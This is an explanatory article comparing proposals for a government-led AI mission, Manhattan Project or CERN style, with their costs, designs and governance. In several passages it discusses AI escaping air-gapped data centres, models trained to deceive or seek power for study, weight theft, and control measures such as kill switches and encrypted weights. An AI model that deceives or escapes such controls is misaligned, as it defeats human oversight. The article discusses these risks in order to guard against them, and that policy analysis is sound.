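# Proposals for a large public mission to manage transformative AI

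## What a public mission for AI would be

A public mission for AI is a proposed government effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon. The government would fund and direct it for a limited time, towards a stated goal. Since 2023, writers from quite different camps have called for one, but they disagree about what it should do, and some propose missions close to what others most fear.

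All these proposals concern transformative AI, meaning AI of any design that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Two related terms describe the AI's ability rather than its effects. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, use artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that is at least at human level in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Levin and Maas doubt that the gap between AGI and superintelligence would be wide, because a machine with human-level understanding would also have a computer's speed and memory.

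Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and misalignment is a system's failure to pursue them. AI governance covers the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that control how people build and use AI. A company could align its own model without solving the governance problem, because the model's owner could still use it to do harm.

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The evaluation group METR reported in November that the length of task these models can manage doubles about every 3.6 months. The models also write most of the code at frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable models. Methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect.

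### Why companies and regulators might not be enough

Companies already do alignment research and governments already regulate, so a proposal for a public mission has to explain what they leave undone. Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) gave an early answer, which is that some useful research has no commercial value. Hammond's example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. No company is rushing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that is easier to understand but performs worse. Outside researchers might want to do this work, but few have access to large models or the computing power to test them. Hammond also considers regulation backward-looking.

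Security is a separate reason for a public mission. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing weights without government help. The government's own expertise is also limited. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls present US capacity insufficient for extreme risks and proposes a much larger version of the Commerce Department's small AI centre, with its own secure computing facilities.

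None of this strictly requires a mission, since research grants could fill the first gap and a security agency the second. But grants can't compel anyone, and compulsion is central to Hammond's plan. It would require the leaders of the top companies to join a public-private venture, disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety.

### The projects that proposals invoke

Hammond concedes that "a Manhattan Project for X" is a cliché of American politics. In 2009, when Congress was considering one for energy, its research arm, the Congressional Research Service, wrote the most useful comparison of the historical cases, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

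The Manhattan Project grew out of fear of a German bomb, although Germany had made almost no progress towards one, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Energy Department's official history. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the project under General Leslie Groves. The first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, roughly fifteen times as much. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for a project they knew nothing about. The public learned of it on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

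Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to industrial plants rather than research. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down $1.89 billion of spending to the end of 1945. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the uranium and plutonium, took 84% of it. Los Alamos took 4%, and a separate line for research and development took another 4%. An AI project with the same proportions would spend most of its money on data centres and very little on researchers.

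Apollo was also mostly a hardware project, but it was public from the start and had a famous deadline. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for people who want an international effort. It is a permanent institution, so its Large Hadron Collider, a single machine that took about ten years to build, is a closer match to a mission. The Human Genome Project read the full sequence of human DNA and published the data as it went. It also ran a programme on ethical, legal and social questions.

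Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to get Covid-19 vaccines made in 2020, worked differently from all of these. Government officials placed large orders in advance and left most of the science to competing companies. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* contrasts this with the Manhattan and Apollo projects, in which the government planned, scheduled and coordinated the work, even where private firms carried it out.

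| Project | Goal | Cost in today's money | Peak share of US GDP | People | Duration | Secrecy | In charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Build an atomic bomb | $33–36 billion | 0.4% | 125,000–130,000 at peak, over 500,000 in all | 1942–1946 | Secret, even from most of Congress | US Army Corps of Engineers |
| Apollo | Land Americans on the Moon and bring them back | About $150 billion, or $309 billion at aerospace prices | 0.4% (all of NASA: 0.8%) | 400,000 | 1960–1973 | Public | NASA |
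| CERN's Large Hadron Collider | Build a machine to study fundamental particles | About $6 billion to build | Not relevant: many countries paid | About 2,500 CERN staff, over 10,000 visiting scientists | About 10 years to build | Open | Council of CERN's member states |
| Human Genome Project | Sequence human DNA | About $6.5 billion | Negligible | Researchers at 20 centres in six countries | 13 years, to 2003 | Open, with rapid release of data | US National Institutes of Health and Energy Department, with foreign partners |
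| Operation Warp Speed | Deliver Covid-19 vaccines, first doses by January 2021 | About $13 billion at launch, more later | Under 0.1% | Small government office; most of the work was in companies | May 2020 to early 2021 | Public aims, partly redacted contracts | US health and defence departments |

The cost conversions are rough, based on a rise in general US prices of about half since 2008 and a quarter since 2020. The Congressional Research Service put the Manhattan Project at $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or about $33 billion at current prices. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) gives $36 billion. The collider and genome figures start from Levin and Maas's estimates of $475 million and $400 million a year.

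Two estimates of Apollo's total cost differ widely. The lower one starts from the Congressional Research Service's figure of $98 billion in 2008 dollars. The higher one, $309 billion, comes from The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, which includes $5.2 billion (in the dollars of the time) for buildings, salaries and overhead, and adjusts for inflation with NASA's index of aerospace prices. Neither is wrong, but the higher estimate isn't comparable with the Manhattan Project's $33 billion.

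Headcounts are just as hard to compare, because some cover peak employment and others cover everyone who took part. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) points out that the usual Manhattan Project figure of about 125,000 is for peak employment. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives a peak of 130,000, a workforce comparable to the American car industry's. The National Park Service counts over 500,000 contributors in total. Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019) gives a round figure of 400,000 for everyone it took to reach the Moon, so the larger Manhattan figure is the closer comparison, if either is comparable.

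### What the same effort would cost now

The share of GDP spent on Apollo is the better measure of how much effort the country made, because the economy was much smaller then. Adjusting for inflation only shows what it would cost to buy the same things again. The two methods give very different figures. In *A new accounting for Apollo*, Dreier gets $264 billion for the programme in 2019 prices and $641 billion when its cost is scaled to the size of the economy.

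The Congressional Research Service found that both projects peaked at 0.4% of GDP in a single year. The St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment* put US GDP at an annual rate of $32.5 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, so the sum is

0.004 × $32.5 trillion = $130 billion a year.

Growth since then barely changes the estimate. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that GDP in current dollars grew at a 6.2% annual rate in the third quarter. That brings the economy to about $33 trillion, 0.4% of which is about $132 billion. Levin and Maas got $80 billion from the same percentage in 2020.

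Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, use 0.8% for the Apollo years, which would now be about $260 billion. Their figure covers all of NASA, which explains only part of the gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, Apollo took $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, and scaling up by that ratio gives only 0.6%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from different budget data.

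Sources disagree about when Manhattan Project spending peaked. Brookings says 1944 and the Congressional Research Service says 1946, but the Congressional Research Service's percentages fit 1944 better. If the peak was 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending, then federal spending was about 40% of GDP, which is right for 1944 and far too high for 1946, when the war was over. The disagreement doesn't affect the dollar figure above, which depends only on the 0.4%.

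So a peak-year effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost something like $130 billion. In 2020 Levin and Maas described a project of that size as effectively beyond the means of the private sector, but that is no longer true. TechRadar reports an estimate from the investment firm Bridgewater that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could together spend around $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, five times the scaled Manhattan peak. A government that matched the Manhattan Project's spending would be a mid-sized customer in the market for AI chips. To change anything, a public mission would have to spend on different things than companies do or use powers they lack.

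Many proposals would need far less than that. Hammond thought "several billion dollars" would pay for training runs well beyond commercial scale at the time. Berg and Ho, who estimate what a national project could do but don't advocate one, assume compute investment at the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. Both proposals use the name "Manhattan Project", but their budgets differ by a factor of ten or more.

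### Four questions that sort the proposals

The historical label is therefore a poor guide to what someone is proposing. It is more useful to ask whether the mission studies AI or builds it, whether it is national or international, whether it is open or secret, and whether it covers only technical safety or also governance and society.

Studying AI and building it can be hard to separate. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, clearly proposed building when it recommended in November 2024 a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed centre would clearly study AI. But Hammond wants the government to train models more powerful than any company would pay for, including ones that may be dangerous, so that it can study them before companies reach that level. His safety project could therefore produce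 the most capable AI in the world as a by-product.

The choice also affects whether anyone can tell when the mission is finished. The Congressional Research Service compared the atomic bomb and the Moon landing with federal research on energy technology, which cost more than either ($118 billion in 2008 dollars, over 35 years) but which most observers rate less successful. It pointed out that the bomb and the landing each had a single clear goal and the government as the customer, while energy research had several conflicting goals and its results had to sell in a market. "Build AGI" is closer to the bomb and the landing, although people would argue about whether a given system qualified, and "Make AI safe" looks more like energy research.

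Whether backers propose a national or international mission depends largely on what they fear. The commission is concerned about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that alarm about a Chinese effort would lead Washington to ask for an AGI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027. Those who fear the race itself favor an international project modeled on CERN. The two approaches can overlap, since Britain sent scientists to every Manhattan Project site, and Hammond expects rules developed at home to lead to an international body later.

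How secret a project would be usually depends on the answers so far, because a government racing a rival has reason to hide its work, while an international research body has reason to publish. Some designs combine secrecy and openness, such as Hammond's, which has top-secret sites, cut off from outside networks, for the riskiest training runs and separate facilities where academics could examine large models. An April 2025 article in Lawfare presents Apollo as a better model than the Manhattan Project and strongly emphasizes public trust, which is difficult to earn in secret.

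Proposals give the least attention to scope. Most of those with "Manhattan" in the title are about the technology itself, but *A+AI* (Byrd, 2024) calls for a "crash project" of research on reducing AI's threats to society, such as disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs, and for large campaigns to educate the public. This would require social research on how work, politics, law, education and public debate change with AI and how they could adapt.

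Seven main positions come out of these choices:

- Governments should fund and direct a large project on AI safety research, with access to the most advanced models.
- A public project should build the most advanced AI itself, so that neither a rival state nor a private company controls it first.
- The shortage is in theory, and a mission should pay people to work out what alignment requires before anyone relies on experiments with current models.
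- Researchers should design the laws, treaties and methods of checking compliance now, because nobody will have time to invent them in a crisis.
- Much of the effort should go to preparing society, since even well-aligned AI could upset work, politics and education.
- Governments should slow the development of advanced AI first, as no research programme can keep up with it otherwise.
- Several institutions with different jobs would do better than one mission, which could fail all at once or gather too much power.

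## The case for a public project on AI safety research

If one company finds a way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, its rivals can copy the method from the published paper, and even people who never use AI are a little safer. Economists call such research a public good because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and the producer can't easily exclude anyone. Markets supply too little of such goods. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that AI safety may be underfunded for this reason, and that a joint project would let everyone who benefits help fund it.

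Suppose an AI safety finding costs $10 million to produce and is worth $4 million to each of five companies. Its total value is $20 million, twice its cost. But a company that paid for it alone would lose $6 million while each of its four competitors gained $4 million, so each company waits for another to go first.

The argument applies best to harms that would fall mainly on people who aren't customers, and to faults in models that nobody sells yet. It doesn't apply to all safety work. Customers avoid models that ignore instructions or leak private data, so companies already have a commercial reason to fix those faults.

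Competition for chips makes the shortage worse. Safety research, capability research (the work of making models stronger) and paying customers all draw on the same compute, the computing power used to train and run models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) starts with a scenario that assumes a company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Public pledges suggest that a much higher safety share once seemed reasonable, at least on paper. Gan recalls that OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence over four years. Bengio and others asked in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

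Bringing its own money would only partly free a public mission from this contest. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic states that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available. When chips are that scarce, a large government order makes other buyers wait longer.

### Hammond's design

Hammond's plan, which the Foundation for American Innovation published in May 2023, goes into some detail about what the government would do. At the time, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected an AI that could compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks to arrive in 2026. Two years earlier they had expected it around 2040. Hammond concluded that the normal machinery of government, with its talks between agencies and comment periods for new rules, would be too slow, and gave the project five functions:

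1. Bring the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to share their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and head off an arms race.
2. Build government-owned data centres with the companies' help and under the tightest security. They would have an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks, so that a powerful AI couldn't escape onto the internet.
3. Compel the companies to work together on safety and alignment research, and to train and test risky models inside secure facilities.
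4. Give academics and other outside scientists large models to take apart.
5. Run a cloud platform on which the government could train models for its own needs. This would keep sensitive data private and act as a hedge against corporate power.

Officials from the Department of Energy, or from a civilian agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would oversee the project. They would first have to decide which research it covered. Hammond suggested three tiers, modelled on the safety levels of biology labs.

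| Tier | Work it covers | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low-risk work that uses or extends existing large models, which in 2023 meant nearly all commercial products | Nothing new |
| Orange | Medium-risk work, such as models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 | Disclose plans in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, keep the model's weights closed |
| Red | High-risk work, including the largest training runs | Train only in secure government data centres, under official oversight, and help plan the most powerful models jointly |

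The disclosure rules would apply to every AI company under US jurisdiction, including those outside the venture. Hammond thought officials could use the compute in a training run as a rough measure of risk, and might have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient. They would also have had to raise it, because GPT-4 was the leading model in 2023 and, on a literal reading, the Orange tier would now cover every serious model on the market. A rule against releasing the weights of models above GPT-4's level would also have stopped American companies from releasing any strong open model since then, which is a much bigger intervention than it seemed at the time.

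The cost figures are also from 2023. Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4 at up to $200 million and that of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in 2023 prices, enough for 120 such training runs. Hammond called the larger sum "pocket change" for the US government, a sixth of what it had lost to unemployment-insurance fraud during the pandemic. The comparison is now out of date, because $24 billion is less than 4% of what four technology companies could together spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

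The money was for training models years before they became economical. Hammond argued that companies train what they can sell and so leave large areas unexplored. Researchers could test the limits of a large model in an isolated data centre and look for deception or attempts to gain power. They could also train models to behave badly on purpose, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed. Hammond thought this too risky for a private company.

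The data centres open to outside researchers would mostly serve as what Hammond called a jobs programme for interpretability, which was slow and labour-intensive. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons (the small units that make up the network) in the much older GPT-2. Only about 1,000 of them (0.3%) accounted for at least 80% of what the neuron did. The method also needs a stronger model than the one it explains, so on its own it can't explain the newest model until a stronger one exists. AI can probably do more of this labour now, which weakens the case for a jobs programme, but outside researchers would still need access to the models.

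### The international versions

The Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe would resemble CERN, or ITER, the multinational fusion experiment. It would have a lot of compute, strong engineers and access to companies' models by agreement, and it would try to attract leading researchers, including some who don't work on safety now. The US and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups would probably start it, and other countries could join later. It wouldn't have to be a treaty organization. It would publish its safety findings, but members could own other inventions jointly or license them cheaply.

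The paper offers only lukewarm support for this idea. A central project could draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they are closest to the models, although joint appointments might help. Companies would also have good reason to refuse access, because an outside researcher could copy a model's weights, imitate the model using its outputs or learn how to rebuild it. Three of the authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so this view of the companies comes from people with inside experience.

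Researchers could do much of this work with less access. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can develop tests for dangerous behaviour through the interface companies offer customers. Interpretability work needs the weights, but perhaps not those of the latest model.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also warns that a shared project might discourage the leading companies from doing their own safety research. The companies would again have a reason to wait for others to do the research, and they could stop funding their own because the public would already be paying for it.

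"CERN for AI" has become a common name for very different kinds of international project. It can mean a shared computing centre for any large AI project, a lab for socially useful work such as medicine and clean energy, or a project that builds the most advanced AI, like the MAGIC institution in *Taking control* (2023). A "CERN for AI Safety" would work only on understanding AI systems and controlling their behaviour, and it wouldn't need to sell anything because it would be publicly funded.

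Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the Ho paper while at OpenAI and has since left the company, thinks vagueness is the main obstacle to the idea. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he says a CERN for AI has a low "policy readiness level" because it lacks a plan detailed enough to answer the obvious doubts, especially about why companies and countries would find it in their interest to join. His open questions include the project's basic goals, which countries would take part, whether it would be a government agency or a nonprofit, how it would make decisions and how anyone would commercialize the results.

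Brundage's sketch starts with secure chips and data centres, because no AI data centre was both large and secure. Joint safety research comes next. Companies would try to break one another's models, and scientists from around the world could study the most advanced systems on site or through special interfaces. An effort to build much more capable AI would follow, so only the first half of the plan is a safety project.

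One company might start by committing 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%, so that nobody takes a large risk at once. Companies and countries could also make promises that take effect only when enough others have signed. Brundage suspects that the whole project would need special permission under antitrust law.

A smaller, related project already exists. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the Ho paper, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero is building an AI that is meant to be honest and act as a guardrail for other systems. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the new money will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. The $300 million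 is roughly a hundredth of Hammond's $24 billion, but it shows that two governments can fund safety research together by backing a nonprofit, without first designing an institution like CERN.

### National or international

A project run by the US government would have a large advantage, because most frontier companies are American and Congress can compel them to cooperate, while an international body would have to ask. A national project is also faster in theory, since one government can decide alone. But the compulsory powers Hammond proposes would probably need new legislation, and the international project Ho and colleagues propose could begin with a few willing partners, so the difference in speed may be small.

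Other countries would trust an international project more than an American one and accept its findings more easily. They have little reason to believe that top-secret American data centres, training the most powerful models in the world, exist for the sake of safety, and the Manhattan label makes that harder to believe. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that in February 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Hammond proposes putting the secure data centres under Wright's department. Companies, however, would trust an international project less, because each new member is another place from which a model could leak. Brundage regards the lack of trust between the US and China as a legitimate reason to be sceptical.

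An international project could also split the cost among its members, but it would face the public-good problem again, because each country would benefit from the research whether or not it paid. The plan to license inventions to members partly addresses this by giving countries that pay something others don't get. Hammond's project would avoid the problem if the US funded it out of its own budget.

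A national project looks like the better starting point for research on the newest models, because it could get access to them more easily, and without access there is little to study. An international project would be better at producing tests that rival governments need to trust, and it could do plenty of useful work on older models.

### If the project starts late

The forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI* describes a scenario in which leading scientists take the danger seriously only when AGI is months or a few years away. A crash project to build a safe version then gets tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, dozens of the best AI scientists and many assistants. The post uses the scenario to work out what research would have to be ready by then, and doesn't argue that the scenario is likely or desirable.

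Money alone would not have been enough when the author was writing. Few top scientists would have joined, because they had no common understanding of the problem. Even 40 highly motivated, well-funded scientists would probably have failed within a few years, because there was no adequate roadmap and conceptual work is hard to divide among many people. Research before the project therefore has to make the danger clear enough that scientists join and agree on what they are solving. It also has to narrow the approaches to one that a large team can develop quickly.

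Commenters on the post compared this with the state of atomic physics in 1942. One of them reduced the uranium bomb to a simple division:

time needed = critical mass of uranium-235 ÷ rate of separating it

The Manhattan Project could estimate how long a bomb would take by dividing the critical mass, the amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, by the rate of production. Early estimates of the critical mass differed by a factor of ten, so the projected time ranged from about one year to ten, but experiments could settle the matter. The theory was so solid that nobody tested the uranium bomb before it was used. One commenter thinks the project still missed a faster route, because better centrifuges would have saved about a year. Alignment has no comparable formula, because nobody knows how much research would be enough or how to measure the rate at which it is being produced.

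Gan's model gives a separate reason to start early. In the model, safety knowledge accumulates and reduces every later danger, so knowledge gained earlier protects against more of them. In one scenario, moving compute from customers to safety, especially in the early months, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these figures as results of assumed risks, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

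Some people now think there is little time left to act on the risks of AI. Craig Scott, who co-runs the publication Pledge for Canada, told a summit in Ottawa on 24 November 2026 that these risks need a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expanded on this on 4 December in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026), which describes AI as already a runaway train and public distrust of it as entirely rational.

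As evidence, Scott cites a Guardian opinion piece in which an anonymous senior AI leader at a large technology company writes that the biggest companies are cutting product-safety managers and rushing products out. One unnamed insider's account doesn't prove much, though it describes what one would expect if the argument about competition is right. Scott also cites Guardian reports from late November that AI companies may have made a discovery in cryptography with large consequences for the secrets of banks and governments. Confidential disclosure of the kind Hammond wanted might have given officials some warning.

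### Could the project create the danger?

A model could escape from the secure data centres in Hammond's proposal and cause the disaster that the safety research was meant to prevent. Hammond accepts this risk and would still choose to investigate the danger under controlled conditions. Hammond argues that if alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, either we are "dead anyway" or the project will produce solid grounds for shutting down AI development.

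The first half of that answer is weak because it assumes that somebody else would build the same model at about the same time. The project was meant to see such models years before companies could afford them, so it would bring the danger forward by those years. The air gap is also less of a barrier than it sounds, because people still have to read what the model writes and decide what to do about it, and the companies' own staff would return to their companies with what they had learned.

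Private spending has grown so much that a project with Hammond's budget wouldn't get ahead of the companies today, so it would add little danger and give little warning. A project large enough to give years of warning would have to outspend the companies, and the objection about added danger would then apply in full. A safer mission would rely more on compulsion than on money. It would make companies open their strongest existing models to public researchers, and would train only smaller models itself, including the ones deliberately trained to misbehave. But it would give up the early look at future models that Hammond most wanted.

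### Research that also makes AI stronger

Safety research can speed up the technology it is supposed to make safe. The usual example is training models on human ratings of their answers. Alignment researchers helped develop this method, which then made chatbots good enough to sell. Gan notes that it is also hard for outsiders to tell safety research from work that advances AI capabilities. A cloud provider can see whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one, but not whether the purpose is safety.

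Safety research that also speeds up capability research isn't always a net loss. In Gan's model, some of the danger builds up with every month that an AI system of a given strength is in use, and some comes with each increase in capability, however fast or slow. Safety knowledge reduces both. A finding that speeds up capability research leaves less time to learn before the next increase, but it also shortens the exposure at each level, so it is still worth having if it adds enough safety knowledge. Spillovers do make planning harder, because Gan finds that committing to a fixed safety share in advance does little harm only when safety work doesn't also advance capability.

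The practical problem for a public project is deciding what to publish. Ho and colleagues would release safety findings and keep other valuable inventions for members, but the two are hard to separate. Hammond's secret sites would leak less. But a safety method that outsiders never see can't protect anyone from the models those outsiders build, and the reason for using public money was that everyone would benefit.

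## The case for a public project that builds the most advanced AI

Outside researchers can publish a safety method, but the company building a model decides whether to use it and when to stop training. Some writers conclude that only the builder of the most advanced AI can reliably make it safe, and that a public authority should therefore build it.

Inspection after the fact may come too late, since a powerful system could do harm during training or internal use. Competition also makes it hard for a company to slow down. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single government project could set one list of limits and keep to it.

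A public project would have that freedom only if nobody was close behind. Otherwise it would be under the same pressure as the companies. Under the national race proposal, the project would outrun its rivals. A coalition of democracies would bring many of them in, and MAGIC would ban everyone else from the field.

### The national race

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that the government pursue AGI through multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Pentagon give the project priority for supplies. The trade news site MeriTalk reports that this came first among 32 recommendations. It also reports that the Commission's definition of AGI covers systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", so the goal was close to superintelligence. Axios (2025) noted that both parties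 wanted to beat China, and that neither the Trump administration nor Congress planned much regulation.

A year later the Commission asked for a large quantum technology programme, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The government's Genesis Mission, from the same month, is mainly about using AI for science.

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that winning the race would also make AI safer. His argument starts with military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition was no larger than the Iraqi army, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would give as great an advantage, and might even be enough to disable a rival's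 nuclear weapons.

The same lead would give developers time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, and thinks developers might have to stop for six months during it or move much of their compute to alignment research. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead, while one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. He proposes that the US offer China and others a deal once it is clear that the US will win, giving them a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in exchange for safety rules. He thinks an earlier treaty is fanciful, because whoever broke it could be decisively ahead within months.

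But if a few months can decide who dominates the world, a government will be very reluctant to give up six months. Also, as of December 2026, the best open models, which are Chinese, are only months behind the strongest American ones. That lead is much closer to Aschenbrenner's bad case than to his good one.

Harris and Harris (2025), of the firm Gladstone AI, argue in *America's Superintelligence Project* that the US has no real lead until it secures its labs. They interviewed over 100 specialists and concluded that the Chinese government had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. A breakthrough at one of these labs might therefore help China's military before it helped the US military.

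Some data-centre components have no supplier outside China. One kind of attack costs about $20,000 and could shut down a multibillion-dollar facility for six months. Sabotage could also lead to theft, because a project that lost its secure data centre would have to either fall behind or move its models somewhere less secure. Teams studying the problem had provisionally concluded that nobody could upgrade existing data centres to the necessary standard, so the project would need new ones.

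Harris and Harris propose that the Energy Department supervise the project and that companies build the AI. Most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could manage such fast-moving work day to day. Private investors would fund improvements to the models' capabilities and take a share of the profits, while the government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

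Much of this is hard to check because many of the sources are anonymous and the published version blacks out key passages, including some about the tools the project would build. The plan also goes beyond defense, since its first step is to actively delay China's progress, before securing American labs and then pushing ahead.

### A coalition of democracies

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the US-led organization that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The paper tentatively recommends this approach over the alternatives.

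| Alternative | What the coalition would do better | What it would do worse |
|---|---|---|
| US government alone | Limit the power of any one country, gain legitimacy, share benefits, perhaps get a larger lead | Move more slowly, make more bureaucratic mistakes, keep secrets less well |
| Private companies under regulation | Reduce racing by holding a monopoly, improve security | Concentrate power, reduce innovation |
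| UN-led project | Get started at all, concede less to authoritarian states, avoid deadlock in the Security Council | Have less legitimacy, probably leave out China and so risk a race or conflict |

The nine founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because of their place in the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later. Members would ban large training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. Forethought describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions and letting the US run the rest.

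The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders would share 15%. Countries that followed the rules, members or not, would share 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, and most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The nine founders would together hold 67% of the votes, just over the two thirds required.

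This limit on American power could disappear by accident. Companies may buy equity but can't vote with it. If they bought the whole 23%, and the rules counted only the shares that carry votes, the American share would be

52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%,

which is more than two thirds. The founders' separate agreement would still restrain the US, but the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the paper, leaves that condition out.

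The project would also have physical checks. Half the computing power would be outside the US, and each founding country's leaders could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model's weights so that at least six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. One method is Shamir's secret sharing, which makes the key a random polynomial's value at zero and gives each country one other point on the curve. For a threshold of six, the polynomial has degree five, so any six points determine it, while five reveal nothing about the key. But a data centre has to decrypt a model to run it, so this protects a stored model much better than a running one.

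The US would get cheaper research, foreign talent and priority access to advanced chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold the machines that make those chips. Forethought admits that such threats are quite unlikely today and would only become plausible if governments thought AGI was close. It also concedes that the US might refuse shared kill switches. In that case, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy its share.

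The project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. That would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for being able to stop and start development. In a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version, the author is less confident about the whole idea, and now gives more weight to a milder intelligence explosion and to the chance that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If that is right, there is much less reason for a public project to build the most advanced AI.

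A related proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would also give the largest training runs to the US and its allies. It would add an international inspectorate and ban exports of advanced chips to countries without certified regulation.

### One permitted developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a more drastic plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, under which one institution would be the only legal developer of advanced AI. Countries that signed the treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations outside that institution. Cloud companies would enforce the limit, since they already track how much computing their customers use, and export controls would keep advanced chips from countries that refused to sign. The plan resembles other writers' proposed agreements to delay superintelligence, except that one laboratory could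 keep developing advanced AI.

MAGIC would begin by building models about as capable as existing ones but provably safe. It would then make them more capable in small steps, and stop whenever it couldn't prove they were safe. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries from narrow systems. Work on ordinary narrow AI, such as software for reading medical scans, could continue outside MAGIC.

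The threshold proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues is out of date, like Hammond's limits from the same year. Forethought's draft treaty sets its threshold at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower theirs even further as algorithms improved, which would mean policing more and more people.

They also note that a single site might be less inventive than many, so they would consider a network of fewer than ten labs. Some safety work could be dangerous if it leaked, because a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could also make the largest models much stronger. To limit leaks, few countries would see the research, though many might join the ban. The paper doesn't address whether governments would agree to a moratorium. If they did, and kept to it, MAGIC could take as long as it needed, which neither the national project nor the coalition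 could guarantee.

### Seven safeguards

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, takes no position on whether the US should build AGI itself. It describes how such a project could go wrong and proposes a safeguard for each failure.

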